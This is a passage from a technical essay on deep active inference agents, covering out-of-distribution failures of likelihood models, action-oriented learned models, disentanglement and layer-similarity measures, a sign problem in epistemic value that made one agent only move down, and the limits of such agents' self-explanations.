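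Calibrated beliefs can also be uninformative. A robot that ignored its camera and always gave the block a 50 per cent chance of being on the right would be perfectly calibrated if blocks were on the right half the time. Error bars that are correct on average can also be too narrow in one corner of the table or in poor light, so the engineer has to test those conditions separately.

### Unfamiliar images

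Free energy seems like a natural way to detect situations the agent has not met before, since one would expect it to be higher for unfamiliar images. If this were reliable, a robot could stop and ask for help whenever its free energy rose too high.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation. They trained Glow, a model that computes the probability density of an image exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN set. The average surprise was 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a house-number image was on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than a CIFAR-10 image. The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing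 and tested it on handwritten digits. Variational autoencoders, which deep active inference agents closely resemble, also assigned lower surprise to the unfamiliar images.

The effect ran only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most marked when the new data are "simpler" than the training data. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) A robot trained on cluttered tables might therefore compute lower surprise for a blank wall or a covered lens than for its own table.

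One proposed explanation is that the point of highest probability density can be far from typical samples. Suppose images were draws from a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws land about 55 units away, where they are on average 1,536 nats more surprising than the centre. A plain image at the centre would have extremely low surprise but look like nothing in the training set. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed a test that flags inputs with unusually low surprise as well as those with unusually high surprise. It worked in several of the difficult cases from the first study.

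The problem was still open in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several remedies, including typicality, comparing the likelihoods of two models, and correcting for image complexity. It objects that they all reduce the evidence to one or a few summary numbers, and instead tests whole batches of data using measurements from many points inside a model. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also takes scores from individual layers, and reports that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. The failure does not affect all data equally. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) presupposes that it is rare in tables of measurements, but this is little help to an agent that learns from camera images.

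Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, suits deep active inference particularly well. It measures how much the model's fit to a single image improves when one adjusts the encoder for that image. A large improvement suggests that the encoder was a poor match for the image, even if the image initially had low surprise.

These experiments used separate images, whereas an agent also compares each image with what it expected to happen next. If the view suddenly changed from a table to a house number, the KL term might jump. The jump would be easy to miss in the total, because the KL term may amount to a few nats and the pixel errors to thousands. An engineer using free energy as an alarm should therefore record the two terms separately, compare each with its normal range, and test the alarm on images both simpler and stranger than the training data.

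### Useful models that are inaccurate

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) argue in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* that an agent may do well with a model that is accurate only about what matters for its goals. The discussion so far has treated an inaccurate state as a failure.

In one study, a simulated bacterium looked for the source of a chemical. At each step it sensed whether the concentration rose or fell in the direction it was facing, then either ran forward or tumbled into a random new direction. Its model had two hidden states, for rising and falling concentration. The link between states and observations was fixed, but the bacterium had to learn how running and tumbling changed the state. It preferred to observe a rising concentration.

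The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One agent minimised expected free energy, which here combined preferences with novelty. The second followed only preferences, the third followed only novelty, and the fourth acted at random. Each agent produced 300 models for every length of training. To compare the models fairly, all agents then used expected free energy to choose actions in a test with no further learning. The test began 400 units from the source and lasted 1,000 steps.

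The agents that minimised expected free energy learned to approach the source after the fewest steps. Those that had explored for novelty or at random also succeeded, but needed more training. Agents that had followed preferences alone hardly improved on untrained models.

The most successful agents did not have the most accurate models. Tschantz and colleagues measured accuracy by the KL divergence between each learned model and one trained on unlimited data. The agents that sought novelty or acted at random had the most accurate models, and those that minimised expected free energy had significantly less accurate ones. The agents that minimised expected free energy had learned more than any other group about running while the concentration was rising, which is what approaching the source requires, and less about everything else. When the researchers reversed the preferences, these agents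 learned most about running while the concentration was falling.

The models were also more accurate for some actions than for others. Agents that followed preferences alone had the least accurate models overall but made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. An engineer who tests a model only on the agent's usual behaviour would therefore overrate it. Testing it on randomly chosen actions as well would show how much its accuracy depends on the action.

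A biased model can also trap the agent. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of the agents that followed preferences alone had models that could not bring them even 50 units closer to the source, and training for 10,000 steps made no difference. One of these agents had learned to expect that tumbling was more likely than running to keep the concentration rising. It tumbled constantly, so it never gathered evidence against this belief. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". They gave a similarly mistaken model to an agent that minimised expected free energy. This agent tumbled for about 900 steps, until there was little left to learn from tumbling, then tried running and corrected its model. All the agents that had learned by minimising expected free energy made at least some progress towards the source.

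Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the models supported good behaviour "because of" their departures from the truth, not just in spite of them, but the simulations support the weaker claim that learning selectively saves data. The more accurate models also led agents to the source after longer training, so inaccuracy was not itself an advantage. Part of the argument for "because of" is that the agent's preferences are false predictions about what it will observe, which its actions then help to make true. This is how active inference encodes goals, and it does not show that errors in the learned part of the model are useful.

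The designers had also fixed what the bacterium's two states meant. A deep agent learns what its state contains as well as how the state changes, so it can leave out whole features of the environment. If the position of a person's hand has never affected the robot's success, the robot's state may not include it, and this omission may not be detectable from the robot's free energy.

### Whether the state represents anything

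Philosophers disagree about whether such states are representations or whether the generative model is only a description scientists use. The dispute began with living things and is largely about the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, claim that every living system has one. Jakob Hohwy concluded that an organism behind such a boundary has to infer the hidden causes of its sensations by representing them. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* recounts his argument and replies that no single boundary is privileged, because organisms consist of blankets within blankets, including one around the brain and one around the body.

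A Markov blanket was originally a tool for working out which variables in a statistical model are relevant to which others. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that finding one in a scientist's model does not establish that the organism has a real boundary or that it performs inference itself. Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues defend the wider use of blankets in *On Bayesian mechanics*. They cite results indicating that, in a very general class of random systems with sparse connections, the probability of finding a suitably defined blanket approaches one as the system grows. This answers doubts about how common blankets are, but it does not show that whatever lies inside one represents what lies outside. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is also poor evidence of a mind. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* more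 cautiously describes the free energy principle as explaining why a thing "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment.

Part of this dispute is easy to settle for the robot at the table. Its encoder, decoder and transition network are files on a computer, which calculates the mean and variance of each belief and uses them to choose an action. The generative model is therefore part of the machine, whether or not anyone describes the robot in these terms. For a bacterium, by contrast, a scientist has to argue that some chemical process plays the role of the belief.

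A programmer can read the code to find where the planner uses the seventh number in the state, but the code doesn't show whether that number represents the position of the block. Free energy doesn't show this either. As the rotation example shows, it can be the same whether one number tracks the position or several numbers each combine the position with the brightness of the lamp. To argue that a number represents the position, someone has to test it by moving the block and by altering the number itself. It should also be possible for the number to be wrong, as when a photograph of a block makes the robot reach for something that isn't there.

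## What experiments found inside trained agents

The simplest way to examine a trained agent is to run its model and look at the predictions, which doesn't require knowing what any single number in the state represents. Ueltzhöffer did this with the mountain car, using neither the real hill nor the encoder. Each run starts from ten zeros, the agent's state before it has sensed anything. At each step, the program draws the next state from the transition network's distribution, then draws sensor readings from the decoder's distributions for that state. The next step starts from the drawn state. Between 100 and 10,000 runs give a good picture of the trajectories that are likely under the model.

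Two of the car's sensors make the samples more informative. One reports the car's own motor command. The agent can climb the hill without this sensor, but including it means the samples also show which pushes the model predicts. The other reports a bell-shaped function of position, which is 1 at the goal (position 1.0) and 0.61 at positions 0.7 and 1.3. If the model has learned this function, its samples should pair a reading of 0.61 with position 0.7 or 1.3, not 1.0.

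Samples that end at the goal are weak evidence of learning, because Ueltzhöffer built the goal into the model by hand. The route to the goal is more informative, and so is what the model predicts for unfamiliar actions. His test with shifted motor commands, described earlier, used such actions and revealed a wrong prediction. Sampling doesn't use the encoder, so it can't show whether the agent's beliefs about real observations are correct.

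### Predicting without images

In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas and colleagues withheld images from an agent while movement continued, and compared its decoded predictions with what it would have seen. They present these examples, from dSprites and Animal-AI, as a simple visual demonstration. The measured results come from the Animal-AI task in which each image was missing with a fixed probability. If images go missing independently, gaps last two steps on average at a probability of 0.5 and ten steps at 0.9.

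The agent could still navigate when the images stopped, but less successfully in longer gaps. Its transition network has no memory of earlier states, so all its information about the arena had to pass through the ten numbers in its state. Fountas and colleagues write that the agent maintains an accurate representation of the world, but navigation doesn't always require one. If a green object is straight ahead when the images stop, an agent that keeps moving forward will reach it without tracking anything else. Comparing the agent with one that repeats its last action during each gap would show how much the predictions contribute.

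Performance also lasted longer when the agent used a lower threshold for ending its search, which makes it plan less. This may be because an unreliable starting state harms long plans more than short ones, but the experiment does not establish the reason. The Animal-AI results may also be hard to reproduce, since Champion and colleagues report struggling to train the agent in that environment.

### Measuring disentanglement

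Fountas and colleagues also measured how strongly the numbers in the state depend on one another. They used total correlation, which compares the distribution of states over many images with the distribution the same numbers would have if they were independent:

TC = KL(q(s) ‖ q(s₁)q(s₂)…q(s₁₀))

Total correlation is zero when the numbers are independent. For two Gaussian numbers with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.14 nats when r = 0.5 and 0.83 nats when r = 0.9.

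On Dynamic dSprites, agents whose precision factor ω varied had significantly lower total correlation than an agent with ω fixed at the same average value or a plain variational autoencoder trained on the same images. The paper's abstract describes this as active inference agents "automatically" creating disentangled representations, but the loss function suggests an explanation less specific to active inference.

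Averaged over images, the penalty for beliefs that differ from the fixed prior N(0, 1) splits exactly into three parts:

average KL = I(S; O) + TC + Σ KL(q(sᵢ) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first part is the information that the state carries about the image, and the second is total correlation. Training any autoencoder with this penalty therefore pushes total correlation down. The agents had this penalty in addition to the usual KL divergence from the transition network's prediction. That KL divergence also favours independence, because the transition network predicts each number separately. The agents' advantage over the plain autoencoder could therefore come from having both penalties instead of only the first.

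The comparison with a fixed ω is more informative, but it doesn't isolate active inference either. The transition network can cancel the effect of a constant ω by learning wider predictions, but if ω rises during training, the predictions become sharper before the network can adjust, which puts extra pressure on the encoder to match them. Fountas and colleagues liken ω to the weight β in a β-VAE, an autoencoder that multiplies its KL term by β to encourage disentanglement. They tied ω to the agreement between habit and planner, but a timer could have raised it on the same schedule, and their comparisons do not include an agent with a timer. Champion and colleagues point out that the formula for ω is part of the model's specification and does not come from variational inference.

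Expected free energy may have had a smaller effect. The four versions of the agent ranked in the same order on total correlation as on reward reconstruction, where the version that only maximised reward did worst. Fountas and colleagues suggest that disentanglement may explain the better reconstructions. But the versions that valued information also visited more positions, and more varied data could have improved both measures.

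Even a total correlation of zero would not show that each number tracks one true factor. The rotated state described earlier, whose two numbers each mix position with brightness, has a total correlation of zero if position and brightness are independent. A state whose numbers vary independently of the image and of each other also has a total correlation of zero.

A state that separates the true factors can have a positive total correlation. For example, if an agent learns to move squares left and hearts right, shape and horizontal position will be correlated in its own data. If the state represents each factor with one number, those numbers will be correlated too. Lowering the total correlation would make this state a worse match for the environment.

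Fountas and colleagues supplement the measurement with traversals, which are images decoded while one number in the state changes and the others stay fixed. Traversals show what changes in the image with that number, such as a shape moving sideways. Since dSprites records the true factors behind each image, a researcher can also measure how well each number predicts each factor on new images.

### Building an agent one network at a time

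Champion and colleagues built their agents in stages so they could trace a failure to the network they had just added. Their 2023 preprint also compares the layers of the finished agents.

The agents had to move squares to the bottom-left corner of a dSprites image, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. Each chosen movement was repeated eight times. A trial ended when the shape crossed the bottom edge. The reward was zero in the middle of the edge, positive towards the correct corner and negative towards the wrong one. If the shape had not crossed after 50 decisions, the trial ended with a reward of −1. Training lasted 500,000 iterations. The table gives the preprint's results and includes DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

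| Agent | Networks | Choice of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Encoder and decoder | Random | Total reward about −7,000 |
| Transition agent | The same plus a transition network | Random | Total reward about −7,000 |
| Critic agent | The same plus a critic that scores actions | Based on the critic | Solved the task only when the critic predicted reward alone |
| Full agent | The same plus a policy network | Based on the policy network | No better than random; 14 of 15 versions crashed |
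| DQN | One network from images to action values | Based on those values | Total reward about 50,000 |

Random play loses reward because many trials run out of time. If every trial ran out of time, 500,000 decisions would make up 10,000 trials, and the total reward would be −10,000.

The most useful comparison is between the "reward agent", whose critic learned to predict future reward, and the "EFE agent", whose critic learned to predict expected free energy. Both agents trained their encoder, decoder and transition network on variational free energy, and Champion and colleagues specify in the 2024 version that training the critic changed only the critic's weights. Any differences in the states the two agents learned must therefore come from differences in the data they collected or from chance variation between runs.

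The reward agent's success also depended on how it turned scores into actions. It solved the task when it always took the best-scoring action, and learned faster when it sometimes acted at random, with a probability that declined during training. It failed when it sampled from a softmax of the scores. Champion and colleagues suspect that the scores were too close together, so sampling was almost random. The action probabilities in the 2024 version fit this explanation, with an entropy that stayed between roughly 1.24 and 1.38 nats, compared with 1.386 for four equally likely actions.

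The two versions of the paper also show that little can be learned about an agent from its raw free energy. In the preprint, the transition agent finished with lower free energy than the autoencoder because its prior could adapt to the previous state. In the 2024 version, it finished with higher free energy because the loss counted two images and two KL terms per training example instead of one of each.

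### Comparing layers

The preprint compares layers using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The researchers ran 5,000 examples through two networks and recorded the activity of every neuron in one layer of each. After subtracting each neuron's mean, they had two tables of numbers, x and y, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. They then computed

CKA(x, y) = ‖yᵀx‖² / (‖xᵀx‖ ‖yᵀy‖)

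where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.81. For larger layers, the score is high if examples that produce similar activity in one layer also do so in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Rotating a layer's activity doesn't change its CKA with other layers. A state with separate numbers for position and brightness therefore has a CKA of 1 with a rotated copy that mixes them. This makes CKA useful for comparing agents that arrange the same information differently, but not for measuring disentanglement.

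CKA can also stay high when a layer loses an important detail. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons, one tracking position with a variance of 1 and the other tracking shape with a variance of 0.1, and a second layer has only the position neuron. Their CKA is 0.995, although the second layer has lost the shape and could not support the sorting task. Champion and colleagues mention a different limitation, that CKA may underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, and they avoid comparing such scores directly.

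In DQN, the first three layers resembled one another and the last two were highly specialised. The autoencoder's early layers resembled DQN's, probably because both networks have to detect edges, but its output layers did not. Adding a transition network changed the layers that output the means and variances of the state. Champion and colleagues take this as a sign that the transition network influences the state, which one would expect because the KL term links that network to the encoder.

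The reward agent and the EFE agent had very similar layers when both always took the best-scoring action. The main exceptions were the variance layers of the encoder and the transition network. When the agents occasionally took random actions, their critics also differed, with the reward agent's critic keeping much more of the encoder's information than the EFE agent's critic did.

These comparisons do not include two runs of the same agent with different random starting weights, so it is hard to judge how much of a difference in CKA comes from the objective and how much from chance.

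### The agent that always moved down

To examine the variance layers, Champion and colleagues fed 5,000 state-action pairs through each transition network. The reward agent's variances were small and changed little. The EFE agent's variances were small for "down" but larger for the other three actions. This suggested that the EFE agent had mostly chosen "down", and a record of the agents' choices confirmed that it had done so almost exclusively. The reward agent had kept using "left" and "right", which it needed to reach the corners.

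The researchers used CKA to decide where to look, but their finding came from the variances. If every variance in one agent had been twice the other's, CKA would still have been 1. The variance layers output logarithms, so doubling every variance adds the same constant to every output, and CKA removes that constant when it subtracts the mean.

Although the agents' data differed, their encoders may have remained similar because every trial began from a random state, so even an agent that only moved down saw all three shapes in many positions. That agent had plenty of data for learning to encode images, but almost none for learning what "left" does. Its transition network was appropriately uncertain about actions the agent had not practised, and anyone who read the variances would have been warned. The plots don't show whether the variances matched the size of the network's errors.

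### Why the agent avoided information

The EFE agent had a drive that was supposed to make it explore, but its formula had the opposite effect. As explained earlier, expected free energy subtracts expected information gain, so an informative action gets a lower and therefore better score. Champion and colleagues start from a correct expression for this part of the score:

E[ln q(s|π) − ln p(s|o)]

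The average here runs over matching pairs of states and observations. They then replace p(s|o) with the encoder's belief about the image the agent actually received, but continue to average over states drawn from the transition network's prediction. The resulting score is

G = KL(prediction ‖ encoder's belief) − ψ × reward

where ψ sets the importance of reward. A KL divergence is never negative, so this term can only make the score worse, and it is zero when the image teaches the agent nothing.

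Suppose the agent gives two states equal probability, and the next image will raise one of them to 0.9. The correct average gives that state a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1. The term is then 0.9 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or −0.368, which improves the score by the expected information gain. The replacement keeps both weights at 0.5, even though the image has made one state unlikely. The term becomes 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or +0.511, so an informative action worsens the agent's score by about half a nat.

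With Gaussian states, the penalty can be much larger than any reward. For example, a state might consist of ten numbers, with an encoder that outputs a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. The transition network might predict the correct means, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for an action the agent has practised and 1.0 for one it has not.

| | Practised action | Unpractised action |
|---|---|---|
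| Correct information term | −2.2 | −16.1 |
| Champion and colleagues' term | +0.6 | +103.9 |

The correct term gives the unpractised action an advantage of about 14 nats, whereas the replacement gives the practised one an advantage of about 103. At ψ = 1, the rewards in the task were far too small to offset that advantage. Each time the agent repeats an action, its transition network gets better at predicting the result, and the advantage of repeating it grows. According to Champion and colleagues, the agent settled on "down" because that action has an average reward of zero. An agent that always chose one of the other actions would run out of time and receive −1.

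Two of their experiments fit this explanation. In one, they trained an agent to maximise reward for 200,000 iterations, then added a fraction of the KL term. Even 1 per cent sharply reduced the reward. In the example above, 1 per cent would still penalise the unpractised action by about one nat, as much as running out of time. In the other, reported in the 2024 version, they increased ψ. With a deeper critic, the EFE agent's performance rose from 0.09 at ψ = 1 to 0.94 at ψ = 1,000, while the reward agent scored 1.0 at both settings. The EFE agent could do the task once the reward was large enough to outweigh the KL term.

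The printed equations may not match the program that was run. The preprint describes choosing the action with the highest expected free energy, which the 2024 version corrects to the lowest. Both versions compute the critic's target from the highest score among the next actions, although it should be the lowest because the score is meant to be minimised. These are probably errors in the text only, because an agent that followed the equations as printed would have sought low rewards, and the reward agent solved the task. The EFE agent's behaviour also matches a program that minimises the KL term.

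### What the published version blames

Champion and colleagues published the later version in *Neural Computation* in November 2024. It omits the layer comparison but keeps the finding about "down". Its explanation of the agent's behaviour partly matches the one above. In both, minimising the KL term brings the outputs of the transition network and encoder together, which rewards the agent for repeating an action it can predict. But Champion and colleagues attribute this to the way the literature divides expected free energy into an epistemic and an extrinsic part, and don't call it a sign error. They conclude that the right formula for epistemic value remains an open question.

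Their main support comes from two simulations with small probability tables. In the first, they make the observations less and less informative, and epistemic value falls as it should. In the second, the observations carry little information about the state, and the researchers move the prior used to compute the posterior away from the agent's prediction. Epistemic value then becomes strongly negative, as if the agent expected to lose information.

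The second result follows from using two different priors. Their epistemic value can be written as

expected information gain − E[KL(q(s|o, π) ‖ p(s|o))]

where q(s|o, π) is the posterior that follows from the agent's own prediction, and p(s|o) is the one computed from the other prior. If the priors agree, the second term disappears and the value cannot be negative. Suppose instead that the agent predicts 50–50, the other prior is 90–10, and the observation is completely uninformative. The information gain is zero, but the epistemic value is −0.511. This is the same half a nat as in the two-state example, and it measures disagreement between distributions, not information.

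The simulations therefore show a hazard for deep agents, whose separate encoder and transition network may disagree. They don't show that the standard formula discourages exploration when its terms are consistent.

The preprint also reports tests of three other versions of the score. One adds the encoder's entropy and subtracts the prediction's entropy, which gives information gain the correct sign. Training this version with occasional random actions ended in numerical failure, so that run can't show whether the correct sign would have helped. The other two versions reverse either the entropies or the direction of the KL divergence, and both penalize information gain.

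Fountas and colleagues' agents provide a better comparison. Their formula for information about states also subtracts the entropy of the prediction and adds the expected entropy after the observation. With this sign, agents that valued information explored more on a similar dSprites task without earning less reward. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the planner, but their results are consistent with the difference in sign.

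Other agents may have the same problem. Champion and colleagues describe an earlier agent, by Millidge, whose score is the negative reward plus a KL divergence between beliefs before and after an observation. They also note extra minus signs in parts of the literature. An engineer can check an implementation by giving the agent two actions with equal reward, one with a predictable result and one that reveals something hidden. The information term should favour the second action.

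### Success with a poor model

In the preprint, Champion and colleagues gave each agent an initial image, then used its transition network and decoder to generate the images that would follow if one action were repeated. The transition agent, which acted randomly and never tried to solve the task, learned the environment best and reproduced the movements very well. The reward agent solved the task but produced noticeably worse sequences. The only full agent that didn't crash performed no better than random on the task. It predicted movements fairly well but had trouble with images of hearts.

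This is probably because the random agent's data is more varied. It tries every action with every shape, while a successful agent mostly repeats the movements that earn reward. The test also favours the random agent, because it involves moving a shape upwards many times in a row, which a good sorter has little reason to do. As with the simulated bacterium in the previous section, a model can be inaccurate overall and still be good enough for the actions its agent chooses.

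This evidence is weaker than the evidence about "down" because the researchers judged example sequences by eye and did not report an error for each action. In the 2024 version, they write that all the agents, including the reward agent, could properly generate images or sequences of images. The contrast in the preprint may therefore depend on training details that changed between the versions.

### Probes and interventions

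Researchers can test whether an agent's state contains a particular fact by training a probe, a small network or linear formula that predicts the fact from the state. If the probe works on new images, the state contains the fact. To test whether the agent uses the fact, researchers can intervene by changing the state and recording whether the action changes. Traversals also change the state, but researchers record the decoded image instead of the action.

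The closest results come from models described earlier. Klindt and colleagues' linear readout recovered joint angles fairly well from a state that did not match the angles one to one. Kwon and colleagues' classifier detected obstacles in imagined states better than chance, but the car avoided none of them, so a successful probe doesn't show that the planner uses the information it detects. In the clearest intervention, removing colour from AXIOM's object identification ended its confusion after a colour change.

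The sorting task would suit an intervention on a neural agent, because the correct movement depends on the shape. A researcher could encode a square and a heart in the same position and find the direction in the state that separates them. They could then shift the square's state along that direction and pass it to the reward agent's critic, which takes the state as input. If the critic uses this shape information, the movement it rates highest should change from left to right. The researcher would also need to test shifts of the same size in random directions, since any large enough disturbance might alter the action.

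## Whether agents can explain their own decisions

Probing and altering a network's state takes a lot of work, and some researchers argue that active inference makes much of it unnecessary. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that, at one level, committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because people can look up what the agent believes and how its beliefs change.

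The cue-and-gamble agent is the strongest example for this argument. We can explain why it favoured the cue from its belief about the reward's location, its preferences and the information it expected to gain, because each had a fixed role in the program. A reinforcement learning network might make the same choice, but its weights don't divide into beliefs, preferences and scores. Albarracin and colleagues add that most machine learning systems don't represent their own uncertainty, so they can't report how confident they were.

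The argument also relies on Albarracin and colleagues' claim that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so a person can read each factor's contribution from the model's structure. This holds for the cue-and-gamble agent, because a person named its states "left" and "right", but not for the ten numbers in Fountas and colleagues' agent. Yet Albarracin and colleagues write that self-report is possible in principle in "any application of active inference".

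### A design for an agent that reports on itself

Albarracin and colleagues propose an architecture in which the agent itself explains its decisions. The lowest level is an ordinary active inference agent, which infers the state of its environment and chooses actions. A second level takes the first level's beliefs as its observations and uses them to infer and control what the agent attends to. A third level does the same with the second level's beliefs, so the agent can track where its attention is. A language model then turns the beliefs at these levels into sentences. For the robot at the table, the lowest level might infer that the block is on the right, and the second level might infer that the robot is relying more on its expectations than on its camera. The language model could then report that the robot was guessing because the box blocked its view.

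The word "transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this work. A system is transparent if people can inspect it. In a usage the paper takes from philosophy, a mental process is transparent if the agent sees the world through it but cannot examine the process itself. The higher levels are meant to make such processes "opaque", so that the agent can report on them.

Albarracin and colleagues did not build or simulate this system. They cite earlier simulations with hand-built models as evidence that agents can report their states. All seven authors list VERSES, the company that later developed AXIOM, among their affiliations, and VERSES supported the paper's open-access publication. They also disclose that they contribute to an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers working group on a "Spatial Web" standard, and they suggest using that group's standards to scale up explainable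 agents. These ties are a reason to want independent tests of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

The language model is a weak point in the design. Albarracin and colleagues themselves call such models black boxes, and a fluent explanation may not match the agent's belief. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) compared language models' explanations with an agent's known beliefs. They found that the explanations justified most of the agent's wrong actions, although the paper lists many limitations of this evidence.

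One possible remedy is to put a structured record between the agent and the language model. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that converts the log of an agent's run into a step-by-step report, then writes a short narrative from that report. Human and language-model judges rated these narratives more faithful and more complete than explanations a language model wrote directly from the log. The report also helps people find where the agent's behaviour did not fit the information it had.

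### An agent that gives reasons for its moves

One of the simulations that Albarracin and colleagues cite does produce explanations, without a language model. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) built an agent that solves the same kind of T-maze as Nuijten and colleagues' agents and then answers a question about its first or second move.

The model has a fast level and a slow one. The fast level tracks the agent's location, which side the reward is on and the words of the conversation. The slow level tracks the stage of the task (solving the maze, hearing the question or answering it), the agent's two moves, the location of the reward and which move the question is about. To answer, the agent fills the gaps in a sentence that begins with "I". If the question is about the first move and the agent believes it went to the cue, the model predicts the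 phrases "did not know", "explored" and "the cue".

In the main simulations, the agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right and collected it. When asked about its first move, it said that it had not known where the reward was and had explored by going to the cue. It said that by its second move it had known, and had gone to the right arm to find the reward. Both answers matched the beliefs Parr and Pezzulo had recorded while the agent was in the maze. As the agent answered, its beliefs about its location went through the same sequence of places again, although it was no longer moving. Parr and Pezzulo had not designed the model to do this, and they compare it to the way rats' brains replay past routes.

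These correct answers are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because the agent infers its reason from its move and does not look up the scores that led to it. If it had gone to the cue out of habit, it would presumably have given the same explanation. The model also treats a move that ends at the reward as evidence that the agent knew where the reward was. Suppose an agent that knows the side goes there 95 per cent of the time, an agent that is guessing gets it right half the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. After a correct move, the probability that the agent knew is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66, so the model would probably mistake a lucky guess for knowledge.

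Parr and Pezzulo also started a simulation by asking the agent to explain its moves, although it had not been in the maze. It first answered that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to the left arm to find it, which made little sense. The agent then heard its own answer and treated it as evidence about what had happened. When asked again, it gave a consistent but false account, saying that it had guessed and got it wrong.

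Parr and Pezzulo treat every explanation of one's own behaviour as a confabulation, more or less constrained by evidence. Their agent could not answer "I don't know". They suggest adding that option but expect it to be difficult, because the agent would have to infer what it does and does not know, and people are often poor at that too. They also caution that a conditional probability is not a statement about causes. In their model, beliefs at the slow level influence both the choice of moves and the later explanation, but the moves do not directly cause the words.

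### A deep agent for mobile networks

More recently, Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026) presented an "explainable" deep active inference agent in *BRAIN* and tested it on a private 5G network. The agent divides the radio capacity of one cell among three services: high-speed data such as video, urgent control signals, and occasional messages from many small devices. Every few tens of milliseconds, it receives figures such as data rates and queue lengths, then sets each service's share of the capacity and the rule for scheduling its traffic. When traffic suddenly surged, the agent's service quality fell less than that of five reinforcement learning agents and recovered faster. This comparison is evidence that the agent adapts well, but it doesn't test the quality of the agent's explanations.

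The explanations are two kinds of plot. One is a heatmap of the agent's belief about the demand for each service, with rows for "Low", "Medium" and "High". The other splits expected free energy into parts for preferences and information gain.

The designers chose and named the three levels of demand. The paper calls the agent deep and reports a training loss, but the agent's algorithm takes a generative model as an input, and the paper does not describe how a network would learn states that correspond to the named levels. BRAIN therefore doesn't show that learned states can be understood without further interpretation.

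Basaran and colleagues interpret the heatmaps by eye. They write, for example, that the demand for high-speed data drops around step 40 and that the belief then spreads across the three levels. They don't report how often the most probable level was the true one, although they ran the devices that generated the traffic. Arrows on the heatmaps mark "Check" actions that gather information, but the only actions listed elsewhere in the paper are capacity shares and scheduling rules, so it is unclear what the agent did at those moments.

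The second kind of plot has a subtler problem, which is that it covers only the action the agent chose. A choice depends on differences between actions, as in this invented example:

| | Allocation A | Allocation B |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with preferences | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected information gain | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Expected free energy** | **−1.0** | **−0.5** |

Both allocations offer the same information, so the agent chooses A only because of its preferences. A plot for A alone would show information gain as the larger part of the score, and an operator might conclude that the agent was exploring. Basaran and colleagues may be right to infer from a large information term that the agent was exploring early in a run, but the plots don't establish it.

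The printed formulas add to the uncertainty. The algorithm subtracts information gain from the score, but one equation adds it, which would penalise exploration, as Champion and colleagues' score did. An equation for updating beliefs also adds entropy where it should subtract it. A program that followed this equation would put all its belief on one level of demand, but the heatmaps show beliefs spread over several levels, so this error is probably only in the text. An operator would still need to know which version of the formulas the program uses before interpreting a plot of their terms.

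Basaran and colleagues describe the explanations as "causal", but they did not test whether altering a belief changed the action, nor did they ask network operators to use the plots. They also write that the built-in explainability of active inference has "yet to be concretely validated", and cite Albarracin and colleagues' proposal.

### Numbers without names

BRAIN's heatmaps would explain much less without the designers' labels. Suppose a network had learned the hidden states, and the agent reported that it gave video more capacity because the seventh number in its state had a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The report could be accurate, yet an operator would learn almost nothing from it. The scores can be just as hard to interpret. If a designer sets the agent's preferences by encoding an image of the goal, a high risk score means only that one list of unnamed numbers is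 far from another.

*Active Inference*, the 2026 paper on characterising agency in AI systems, defends the claim that active inference agents are transparent by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. The agents are mechanistically transparent because each variable has a defined role in a probability calculation, and semantically transparent because people can interpret the variables as beliefs and desires. But someone can know that a number is part of a belief without knowing what the belief is about. The paper partly accepts this when it says that explainability improves if each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning from images alone does not guarantee this correspondence.

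The numbers inside an agent can partly explain its decisions even when nobody has labelled what they represent. In the case of the agent that only moved down, the variances that revealed the problem showed which actions its model was unsure about, although its states had no labels.

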